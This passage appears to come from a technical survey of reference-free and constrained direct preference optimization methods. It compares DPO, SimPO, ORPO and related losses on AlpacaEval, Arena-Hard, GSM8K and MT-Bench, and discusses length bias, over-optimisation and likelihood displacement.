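Both optima are for β = 1. Without the reference, the policy almost always writes in the format that best identifies the large model, although the large model rarely uses it. At β = 0.1, training with the exact reference fails too, because the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power and the headings get nearly all the probability. A short training run may never approach these optima.

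An easy contrast also slows learning about anything else. Suppose 99% of the chosen answers and 1% of the rejected ones open with a certain phrase. In 98% of pairs, only the chosen answer has the phrase. A model that has learned how well the phrase predicts the label gives those pairs the right label with probability 99.99%, so each has a weight of about 0.0001 in the gradient. The model then has to learn about quality almost entirely from the other 2% of pairs.

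UltraFeedback and Nectar are milder cases. As Lin and colleagues describe them, several models answered each prompt and GPT-4 chose between the answers, so the source of an answer doesn't determine its label. The source still helps predict the label if GPT-4 usually prefers the stronger model. Sampling both answers from one model removes that clue, but refusal rates collapsed on such pairs in the 2024 experiments.

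### Labels, tokens or a missing reference

Surface-form learning has at least three possible causes, and each calls for a different comparison.

**Bias in the labels.** If judges prefer long answers, or only the better model uses headings, a model must learn length or headings to predict the labels well. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs would learn them too, as the verbosity of RLHF policies suggests. To measure the effect of this bias, one can balance the feature between chosen and rejected answers and retrain.

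**The token-based form of the implicit reward.** The comparison by Razin and colleagues isolates this cause best, because the implicit and explicit reward models had the same labels, data and starting models. Their account is supported by a third kind of scorer, in which the language model is prompted to judge whether an answer is good and the probability of "Yes" is the score. Trained on UltraFeedback, this scorer reached 66.7% accuracy on paraphrased answers, close to the explicit model's 68.7%, though it used a different loss. Its score is also a token probability, but the token is always "Yes", however the answer is worded.

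The paper also rules out the idea that implicit models rank poorly because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In one test, Pythia-1B had to recognise routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit one, but wrote no correct routes.

The main experiments used a copy of the starting model as the reference, so their failures occurred with a reference in place. In an additional test, the researchers removed it and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with the policy's own log-probability as the score. As with the reference, the model was weaker than explicit models on reworded answers and as good or better on new domains. One would expect this from the theorem on unseen tokens, because a reference changes only the weights of the updates, and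 no update reaches the output vectors of those tokens. Their ranking under the policy therefore stays as it was before training.

The additional test shows that the reference does not cause implicit models to rank worse than explicit ones. It is weaker evidence on whether removing the reference makes surface-form learning worse, because it covers one model and measures the ranking of given texts, not what the policy writes. The score without a reference also dropped the factor β, which amounts to raising β from 0.01 to 1, so that run may have stopped learning from most pairs much earlier.

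To isolate the effect of the reference, an experiment would train several policies with the same starting weights, preference pairs, β and learning rate. Each policy would use a different reference, either a copy of the starting model, a constant, a unigram model or a strong model of unrelated text. The training pairs would contain planted cues unrelated to quality, such as an opening phrase on 90% of the chosen answers. In the test pairs, the phrase would appear on the worse answer. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs would show how strongly the labels alone teach the cue.

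The implicit reward would be the wrong measure for this comparison, because it changes with the reference even if the policy doesn't. The change in the policy margin since the start of training is comparable across runs. Researchers would also need to sample each policy's answers to new prompts, count how often the phrase appears, and judge the quality of answers of similar length. Because the reference affects how soon a pair loses its weight, the runs should be compared at an equal fit to the labels as well as after equal numbers of steps.

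The gradient suggests that, at least early in training, removing the reference in such an experiment should matter most for features that go with large reference margins. Length is the obvious one, because a constant reference at first gives extra weight to pairs with a longer chosen answer. A common opening phrase changes an answer's log-probability by only a few nats, so the policy should learn it about equally fast with or without a reference.

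## Benchmark comparisons of methods that use no reference

In published comparisons, methods without a reference often score better than DPO, though they should score worse if contrastive training needs an adequate reference. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that SimPO, which has no reference model, beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their main settings. Yuan and colleagues, who argue for keeping the reference on some pairs, acknowledge that losses without one often outperform DPO. The base models date from 2023 and 2024, but papers from 2026 still use them for such comparisons.

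### Three losses and possible substitutes for the reference

SimPO and ORPO both score an answer by its average log-probability per token. Write

$$\bar p(y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big)$$

for the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. In this notation, the SimPO loss given earlier is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\bar p(y_w)-\beta\log\bar p(y_l)-\gamma\big)$, where γ is the target margin. ORPO contrasts odds instead of probabilities and adds a loss on the chosen text:

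$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log\bar p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\bar p(y_w)}{1-\bar p(y_w)}-\log\frac{\bar p(y_l)}{1-\bar p(y_l)}\right)$$

The third loss, from *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), uses the policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ without dividing by length:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

*InPars+* (2025) describes this method as DPO with a uniform prior in place of the reference.

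The loss on the chosen text (the text term) is the most obvious substitute for a reference, because it penalises the policy whenever the chosen answer becomes improbable. Meng and colleagues ran Contrastive Preference Optimization with λ = 1 and β of at most 0.1. Taking the formula as written, the text term then acts on the chosen answer at least ten times as strongly as the contrast does, so the method is mostly supervised fine-tuning with a weak preference signal. Text terms were common before ORPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes them in two earlier losses without a reference, SLiC-HF and RRHF. SLiC-HF can apply its text term to the best answer that the starting model wrote, which keeps the policy close to that model's own output.

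ORPO's odds ratio may also help a little. The gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of $\log\bar p$ multiplied by $1/(1-\bar p)$. If the average token probability is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.3 for the rejected one, the factors are 2.0 and 1.4, so training raises the chosen answer more than it lowers the rejected one. *ORPO* (2024) gives this milder suppression of rejected answers as the reason for using odds.

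SimPO has no text term, so length normalisation is the only part of its loss that could replace the reference. It does replace the reference in correcting a length bias. As shown earlier, training with a constant reference at first gives more weight to pairs whose chosen answer is longer. A reference copied from the starting policy removes this bias, and SimPO largely removes it by comparing per-token averages. But dividing by length does nothing to make gibberish improbable, and the SimPO loss hardly limits how far training can go. At β = 2 and γ = 1.6, which Meng and colleagues used for one of their models, a pair's weight falls to 0.05 only when the chosen answer's average log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by 2.3 nats per token, or about 450 nats in total for answers of 200 tokens.

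The other constraints must therefore come from outside the loss. Meng and colleagues name a small learning rate, preference data that cover many kinds of task, and the tendency of language models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They used learning rates between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ and made one pass over roughly 60,000 pairs in batches of 128, which is fewer than 500 updates. They also report that SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model stayed reasonably small. However, they measured it on held-out chosen answers, not on text the policy wrote, so they could have missed drift elsewhere.

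### SimPO's lead over DPO

Meng and colleagues used two kinds of starting model. For the first, they fine-tuned a base model on chat data (UltraChat) and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs, whose answers came from other models. For the second, they took a public instruction-tuned model, sampled five answers from it for each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small reward model to pick the best and the worst. In this second setup, the reference model generated all the answers, as the original DPO recipe requires. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

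| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | Contrastive Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 28.5 | 28.9 |

(Another table in the paper gives 12.3 instead of 10.8 for Contrastive Preference Optimization on the fine-tuned Llama model.)

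The standard deviations are between 0.7 and 1.4 points, so SimPO's leads of 3.8 to 6.4 points are larger than the noise. The two methods with a text term scored below DPO in every comparison. All the reference-free methods beat the starting models, and there is no sign in these scores that any model had stopped writing usable answers.

Better labels removed SimPO's lead over DPO in the raw win rate but not in the length-controlled one. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO had a raw win rate of 40.5% and DPO 37.9%. When a stronger reward model chose the preference pairs, both reached 47.5%, while SimPO's length-controlled lead grew from 4.4 points to 5.5 (53.7% against 48.2%). Meng and colleagues attribute the larger lead to SimPO's shorter answers. They also remark that a strong starting model and good data make the differences between algorithms less pronounced, but for SimPO and DPO on this benchmark,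 this holds only for the raw win rate.

### Was DPO badly tuned?

The comparison may have favoured SimPO. Meng and colleagues searched the same four learning rates for every method, but only three values of β for DPO, none below 0.01. For SimPO they listed two values of β and six of γ, which allows 48 combinations against 12 for DPO. They also found that a smaller β improved DPO on the fine-tuned Mistral model, so the best value may have been outside the range they searched.

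A larger study supports this reply. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, testing at least six values of β for each method and up to four learning rates for most. The experiments used about 651 GPU-days. The best β for DPO was 0.003 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.005 on Mistral-7B, both below the range that Meng and colleagues searched.

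After this tuning, SimPO no longer had a clear lead. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions, with confidence intervals of about ±2 points. On Mistral-7B, SimPO did best on Arena-Hard, and IPO, which uses a reference, did best on AlpacaEval 2. On summaries of Reddit posts, the four methods each won between 90.2% and 91.6% of comparisons. The tuning was still not perfectly even, since SimPO was run with only one learning rate on Llama-3.1-8B.

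Better tuning thus explains much of SimPO's lead, but it did not put DPO ahead, as it should have if the reference were essential. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference between methods that compare the two answers with each other (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four methods that separately raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. The second group did worse on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Both groups include methods with and without a reference.

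The tuned values of β suggest why the reference mattered so little. DPO's best β was 0.003, and at that value, replacing a reference margin of −10 with zero changes a pair's weight by less than 0.01. DPO was therefore close to a reference-free method for every pair whose reference margin was not in the hundreds. SimPO's best β on the same model was 1.0, which for 300-token answers amounts to 0.0033 per nat of total log-probability, almost the same as DPO's value. If so, the plain constant-reference loss at β = 0.003 should nearly match DPO in a one-pass run, but Gorbatovski and colleagues did not include that loss.

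Such a small β is not always safe. In Liu, Liu and Cohan's runs, DPO with β = 0.005 ruined the Tulu model. They trained for three passes over the data instead of one, but the model and other settings also differed, so the comparison only suggests that a short run protects the policy.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the starting weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, about 2,000 to 208,000 conversations, before applying each method. With 10% of the data, all methods reached at least 95% of their final scores. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO, the two methods that compare answers against a reference, did better than SimPO and ORPO. This would be expected if ordinary fine-tuning partly substitutes for a reference. The evidence is modest, though, because they reused settings tuned for the fully fine-tuned model, which may suit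 some methods better than others when there is little fine-tuning.

### Removing the normalisation and the text term

Ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a method and retrain, come closer to a test without any constraint. Meng and colleagues removed each of SimPO's two additions, and in a later appendix added length normalisation to DPO. The scores are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

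| Loss | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin γ | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Removing length normalisation from SimPO leaves the constant-reference loss plus a margin. This lowered the score by about ten points on the first model and thirteen on the second, putting it below DPO on both. Meng and colleagues report that the resulting models wrote long and repetitive text. The results in the first column closely resemble those of Liu, Liu and Cohan, who used the reference-free loss alone. Both groups found that contrastive training without a reference or normalisation improves a fine-tuned Mistral model somewhat, but much less than DPO does.

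The value of β may confound the ablation. SimPO divides log-probabilities by the response length, a few hundred tokens, so a β of 2 is roughly as strong as a β of 0.01 in DPO. If the ablation removed the division but kept β at 2, the effective β rose about two-hundredfold, which may explain part of the loss of quality.

The third and fifth rows of the table best isolate the effect of the reference. Both losses use length normalisation and no margin, and differ only in whether they contain a reference. The version with a reference scored 4.2 points higher on the fine-tuned Mistral model but 9.2 points lower on Mistral-7B-Instruct, although there the reference had generated every answer in the data. These results conflict, and the second may be another case of poor tuning, since length normalisation also changes the suitable range of β for DPO. On the fine-tuned Mistral model, DPO with length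 normalisation came within half a point of SimPO, so SimPO's advantage there did not come from removing the reference.

Gorbatovski and colleagues removed ORPO's text term. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the chosen answers from UltraFeedback, then trained on the pairs.

| Method | Starting point | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO with its text term | base model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
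| ORPO with its text term | fine-tuned model | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO without its text term | fine-tuned model | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| DPO | fine-tuned model | 23.4 | 17.5 |

The third run matched DPO with neither a reference nor a text term, which is evidence against the claim that a missing reference leads to degeneration. Gorbatovski and colleagues correctly point out that ORPO's contrast can be written as a sum that includes $-\log\bar p(y_w)$, but another part of the sum offsets this term, so it does not act as a hidden text term. The contrast depends only on the ratio of the two answers' odds, so it stays the same however far both odds fall by the same factor, and nothing else in this loss anchors the absolute probability of the chosen text.

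The remaining components were length normalisation, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a single pass over the data and a starting model that had already been trained on the chosen answers. Starting from that model keeps the text term but applies it before the contrast instead of alongside it. The policy learns the same thing about fluent text either way, and the short contrastive stage leaves little time to undo this.

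The ablations suggest that normalisation matters more than a text term for chat scores. SimPO did badly without normalisation, while ORPO did well without a text term when it kept its normalisation. However, the two results come from different models and groups, and no run removed both normalisation and the text term from ORPO.

### Mathematics and knowledge tests

The text term looks much more useful on mathematics. Meng and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with numerical answers. The table gives the percentage of problems they solved.

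| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | Contrastive Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 | 33.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 | 67.4 |

SimPO's score fell in all four settings, by up to 18 points. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lost as much even though it had a matched reference whose own answers made up the data, so a missing reference cannot be the main cause there. On the fine-tuned Llama model, however, SimPO lost twice as much as DPO. The two methods with a text term mostly kept or improved their scores, but a text term does not always prevent a loss. RRHF has one, and its score on the fine-tuned Mistral model fell from 28.1% to 4.8%.

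Meng and colleagues suggest that preference training may fail to raise the probability of the chosen answers even as their margin over the rejected ones grows, an effect called likelihood displacement. This would be especially harmful in mathematics, where one wrong digit can make an answer wrong. They also mention that the tests may have used a different prompt format from the training.

Adding a text term to SimPO raised its GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%. A developer who looked only at the chat benchmark would have removed the term, even though the model scored higher on math with it.

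The learning rate had a similar effect. After Meng and colleagues released their models, users complained of worse results on mathematics and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The group then retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at lower learning rates and tested the models without worked examples in the prompt.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
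|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| $10^{-6}$ (the released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ raised the chat score by nine points and lowered the mathematics score by twenty. This is mild off-distribution damage, yet the damaged model scored highest on the chat benchmark. There is no matching learning-rate series for DPO, so it is unclear whether a reference would have made the higher rate safer.

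The damage also depends on the starting model. Gemma-2-9B-it scored 87.4% on GSM8K before training and between 87.4% and 88.3% after SimPO training at three learning rates up to $10^{-6}$. Its MMLU score stayed within 1.2 points of the original. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.1% to as much as 72.4%, compared with 67.8% for DPO. Meng and colleagues do not explain why the Llama and Gemma models differ.

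### What a model judge rewards

Chat benchmarks may reward the surface features that a reference-free method is prone to learn. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use a GPT-4 model as the judge, and such judges tend to prefer longer answers. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with Contrastive Preference Optimization wrote answers to AlpacaEval's instructions that were 79% longer than those it wrote when trained with DPO. Its raw win rate was higher than with DPO (28.8% against 24.9%), but its length-controlled win rate was lower (23.8% against 26.8%). Contrastive Preference Optimization ranked first of nine methods on Arena-Hard, which had no length correction in these tests.

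Dubois and colleagues introduced the length correction for AlpacaEval in 2024. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is, and how much longer the answer is than the baseline's. They then set the length difference to zero and compute the predicted win rate. For example, if a model's own term contributes −1.0 to the log-odds of winning and its extra length contributes +0.6, its raw win rate is about 40% and its length-controlled rate is 27%.

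The regression has no term for headings, bullet points, bold type or a confident tone. If a model always uses headings, and the judge's preference for them adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the regression attributes that 0.5 to the model's quality. Without the headings, the length-controlled rate in the example would be 18%. The correction's accuracy also depends on how well the regression describes the judge. If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the prediction for equal lengths is an extrapolation.

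A length-controlled win rate above the raw one is weak evidence of little length exploitation. The correction compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, so a model can write much longer answers than it did before training and still benefit if GPT-4 Turbo's are longer. Meng and colleagues cite this evidence for SimPO, saying that its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one, but on Mistral-7B-Instruct it was lower, at 32.1% against 34.8%.

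The examples printed by Meng and colleagues suggest that format matters too. Asked how to tell whether someone is really interested in a conversation, the DPO model gave six numbered points. The SimPO model gave similar advice under three headings with sub-points, and Meng and colleagues judge that answer better because of its structure. In another example, they prefer a long, formatted answer about Argentine Spanish to a short one that correctly named the language. Readers may well share these preferences, but if a benchmark's judge does too, a higher score could reflect either better content or only a learned layout.

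Human votes offer a partial check. Gemma-2-9B-it rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena after training with SimPO, as of September 2024. Length and format can also sway human voters, and Meng and colleagues report no DPO version of the model on that leaderboard. The result therefore supports SimPO but does not show whether removing the reference helped.

In one experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions and, instead of using judges, checked the final answers automatically on six test sets. The average success rate was 22.2% after fine-tuning, 30.2% with DPO, 29.7% with ORPO's contrast alone and 28.9% with SimPO. The standard deviations were at most 0.4 points, so DPO's lead over SimPO is probably real, though small compared with every method's gain over fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a model can learn correct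 reasoning without a reference, but because the training pairs and tests were all mathematical, it does not show how the model would write about anything else.

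## Experiments that add a constraint

If DPO fails because the policy drifts too far from its starting model, constraining that drift should prevent the failure. Researchers have added several kinds of constraint to DPO. Most of these experiments keep the usual matched reference in the loss, so they test whether DPO needs more constraint than the reference provides.

### Quality rises and then falls as the policy drifts

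Over-optimisation means that a policy's quality declines while its training objective keeps improving. In 2022 Gao and colleagues described it for RLHF with a curve that relates quality to the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to each set of runs. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, quality peaks at a divergence of 20 nats and returns to its starting level by 148 nats.

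Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC in a 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rafailov and colleagues found that quality fell beyond a certain divergence at every model size, most clearly in the smaller models. Penalising length did not prevent the decline, which they attributed to the data's poor coverage.

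Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the decline under tighter control. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on summaries of Reddit posts and used one "golden" reward model both to label the preference pairs and to judge the results, so a fall in the score can't come from the labels and the judge disagreeing. At β = 0.01, DPO performed best after 30% to 40% of the data, then got worse as its divergence grew.

Divergence and training time increase together in such runs, so the curves alone can't show that divergence causes the decline. Testing that requires limiting the divergence and seeing whether quality improves.

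### A KL penalty on text the policy writes

Hybrid preference optimization adds the missing penalty directly:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Song and colleagues tested the constraint on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models. They trained for one pass over about 93,000 pairs, with β = 0.05 and λ = 0.0001, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They used GPT-4 to judge 600 summaries.

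| Model | Method | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Hybrid preference optimization | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Hybrid preference optimization | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The penalty clearly reduced the divergence. The win rate also rose, but the smaller model's four-point gain is only about twice its standard error. In a separate run of five passes, the penalty limited the growth in divergence that came with overfitting.

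The penalised policies were still far from the reference. Their summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger policy's KL divergence of 49 nats amounts to at least 0.92 nats per token. This means the larger policy gave the tokens it wrote at least 2.5 times the probability that the reference gave them, as a geometric average. It still won half of its comparisons, so a large KL divergence does not necessarily mean broken text.

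Even such a small λ had an effect because pairs lose weight during training. A new pair has a weight of 0.5, so at β = 0.05 it pushes on each answer's log-probability with a strength of 0.025. If two sampled answers have log-ratios 20 nats apart, the penalty pushes with a strength of about 0.002, which is much weaker than a new pair but stronger than a pair whose weight has fallen below 0.04. The penalty therefore matters mainly late in training, when most pairs have low weights and drift would otherwise continue.

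The comparison lacks a DPO run at 27 nats, so we can't tell whether the sampled text matters or whether any method of keeping the model closer to the reference would work as well. Raising β or lowering the learning rate would also have reduced DPO's divergence without extra computation, but the results include only one DPO setting per model. Sampling also made training about three times slower, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO still achieves higher win rates on this task.

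They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, changing only its last four layers. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10, the model scored 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after hybrid preference optimization. Its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 26.0%, 28.4% and 30.7%, in the same order. However, the penalty in these runs also included 0.02 nats per token of length. This is the same as using a reference that makes every additional token 2% less probable, so length control may explain part of the improvement.

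Two methods from 2026 also sample text from the policy, but their results provide little evidence about the effect of a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues use the sampled divergence only to shorten the steps of their random-search method, ComPO. With this damping, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores rose from 16.2% to 17.4% for Qwen3-4B, from 12.4% to 12.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 40.0% to 42.1% for Gemma-3-4B. Each score is a single result, and their earlier repeated runs on another model varied by about a point. A fixed smaller step might have worked equally well.

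The other method is GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, developed for tasks with several sampled answers per prompt. (They are not the group that studied reference models.) It contrasts each answer with all the worse answers in its group. The loss includes a KL term whose coefficient decays to zero during training:

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big)$$

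The value of this term measures divergence per token, but its gradient doesn't move the policy towards the reference. Differentiating the expression with the samples held fixed removes the reference, which has no trainable parameters, and leaves the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/|y_i|$. Averaged over the policy's own samples, that equals the gradient of the mean of $1/|y|$, so minimising the term would make answers slightly longer. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the gradient of each sample's log-probability by its log-ratio, which they treat as a constant. If GraphDPO's code follows the printed formula, its good results don't come from a KL penalty.

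### A divergence that charges more for large increases

The KL penalty charges for the logarithm of the ratio $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so it charges only 6.9 nats for an answer that has become a thousand times as probable. Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that this is too lenient. Their chi-squared preference optimization adds a chi-squared divergence, which charges in proportion to $z$ itself. If one adds half of this divergence to the KL divergence in the RLHF objective and repeats the derivation of DPO, the loss becomes

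$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\varphi(z_w)-\beta\,\varphi(z_l)\big),\qquad \varphi(z)=z+\log z$$

where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios for the chosen and rejected answers. DPO has $\varphi(z)=\log z$.

The chi-squared term makes a large difference when a reward model makes a mistake. In the earlier example with a clear, a vague and a gibberish answer, the KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.2 gave gibberish a probability of 97%. With the chi-squared term and the same rewards, reference and β, the clear answer gets 97%, the vague one 2% and gibberish 1%. The probability of an answer then grows roughly in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially.

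When training on pairs, the new term favours raising chosen answers over lowering rejected ones. A small change in an answer's log-probability changes $\varphi$ by $1+z$ times as much. If the chosen answer has become five times as probable and the rejected one a hundred times less probable, this factor is 6 for the chosen answer and 1.01 for the rejected one. But if both answers have become much less probable, both factors are close to 1 and the loss behaves like DPO again.

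The policy can therefore still move probability to unseen text under the new term. In the earlier example with one unseen answer and β = 1, a policy that gives the chosen, rejected and unseen answers 56%, 34% and 10% minimises the new loss. The drifted policy, which gives the unseen answer 99%, also minimises it almost exactly, since its difference in $\varphi$ is 1.01 and the ideal is 1.

In the summarisation runs by Nguyen and colleagues, chi-squared preference optimization was the only earlier method that resisted over-optimisation at β = 0.01. On chat, at β = 0.05, it scored highest of five methods on AlpacaEval 2 and lowest on MT-Bench.

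### Keeping the chosen answer probable

Other methods try to prevent likelihood displacement. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference. With $\ell_w=\log z_w$ and $\ell_l=\log z_l$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_w-\ell_l-\lambda\max(0,-\ell_w)\big]\Big)$$

DPO-Shift, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor $f$, usually below 1:

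$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_w-f\,\beta\,\ell_l\big)$$

(This is not the group behind Constrained Preference Optimization.)

When the chosen answer is below its reference probability, the bracket in DPO-Positive equals $(1+\lambda)\ell_w-\ell_l$, which is DPO-Shift with $f=1/(1+\lambda)$ and a β that is $1+\lambda$ times as large. DPO-Positive thus lowers the relative weight of the rejected answer only in this case. Neither method sets a hard floor on the chosen answer's probability. If the rejected answer's probability falls far enough, the loss is close to zero and no longer raises the chosen answer's probability.

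Both methods use a loss that, unlike DPO's, depends on the absolute level of the two probabilities. Suppose β = 0.1 and training lowers both log-probabilities by 100 nats. The number inside DPO's sigmoid doesn't change. With $f=0.95$ it falls by 0.5, which raises the loss. With $f=1.05$ it rises by 0.5, which lowers the loss even though the pair is no better separated.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on UltraFeedback with many values of $f$, using the fine-tuned starting model as the reference. The table gives MT-Bench scores judged by GPT-4o.

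| $f$ | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.75 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 1.05 | unreadable output | not reported |

In the last row, changing one coefficient by 5% made Llama's output unreadable, even though the loss contained a matched reference. In DPO, whatever the two answers share largely cancels from the update. At $f=1.05$, each pair leaves a small push against the shared part, which includes ordinary fluent language, and these pushes add up over tens of thousands of pairs. DPO itself only narrowly avoids this failure, at least for this model and learning rate.

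Moving further to the safe side raised the chosen answers' probability much more than it improved quality. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on held-out chosen answers and found 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 with $f=0.95$. The difference is about 1.4 nats per token, or 290 nats over a 200-token answer. Yet $f=0.95$ did not beat DPO on MT-Bench for either model. The best values of $f$ scored slightly higher than DPO, but on Llama that gap was smaller than the 0.3-point difference between the scores for neighbouring values of $f$.

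DPO-Shift beat DPO when Llama-3.3-70B judged their answers. The judge was shown the dataset's preferred answer and told to consider how close each model's answer came to it. That instruction favours a method designed to keep preferred answers probable. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO's answers were longer and less meaningful, but this is hard to weigh without a count.

Yang and colleagues predict that a smaller $f$ will make the chosen answers more probable but reduce ranking accuracy. According to their theorem, the gain from one training step depends on whether the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities point in similar directions. In the starting Llama model, they did so for 71% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs. When the gradients oppose each other, lowering the rejected answer's probability helps raise the chosen answer's, and a smaller $f$ weakens this effect.

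A simpler remedy is to add a negative log-likelihood term for the chosen answer, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the DPO loss, as Pang and colleagues did for reasoning tasks in 2024. Unlike DPO-Positive's penalty, this term still acts once the policy has separated the pair. However, DPO with this term still over-optimised at β = 0.01 in Nguyen and colleagues' runs. The term encourages the policy to keep good answers likely but only weakly penalises bad ones. A policy that copies the data 90% of the time and writes nonsense otherwise has a log-likelihood only about 0.1 nats per answer lower than one that always copies the data.

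Choosing the pairs may be more effective. Chen and colleagues note that Razin and colleagues reduced displacement more by removing pairs with high CHES scores, meaning pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly, than by adding a text term. Chen and colleagues tried a cruder filter, removing pairs whose two answers had nearly the same log-probability under the reference model, but this barely changed DPO's scores.

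ComPO then used 100 of the removed pairs to adjust only the output layer. This raised the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.9% to 26.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 32.9% to 35.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one printed example, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 0.03 nats and the rejected answer's fell by 0.11. But the Mistral model's score on Arena-Hard fell from 14.2% to 10.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this benchmark favours longer answers, since the final model's answers were shorter than those from ordinary DPO.

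### Giving less weight to answers the policy has abandoned

Nguyen and colleagues start from an approximation of the DPO loss for small relative margins. With $m=\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$,

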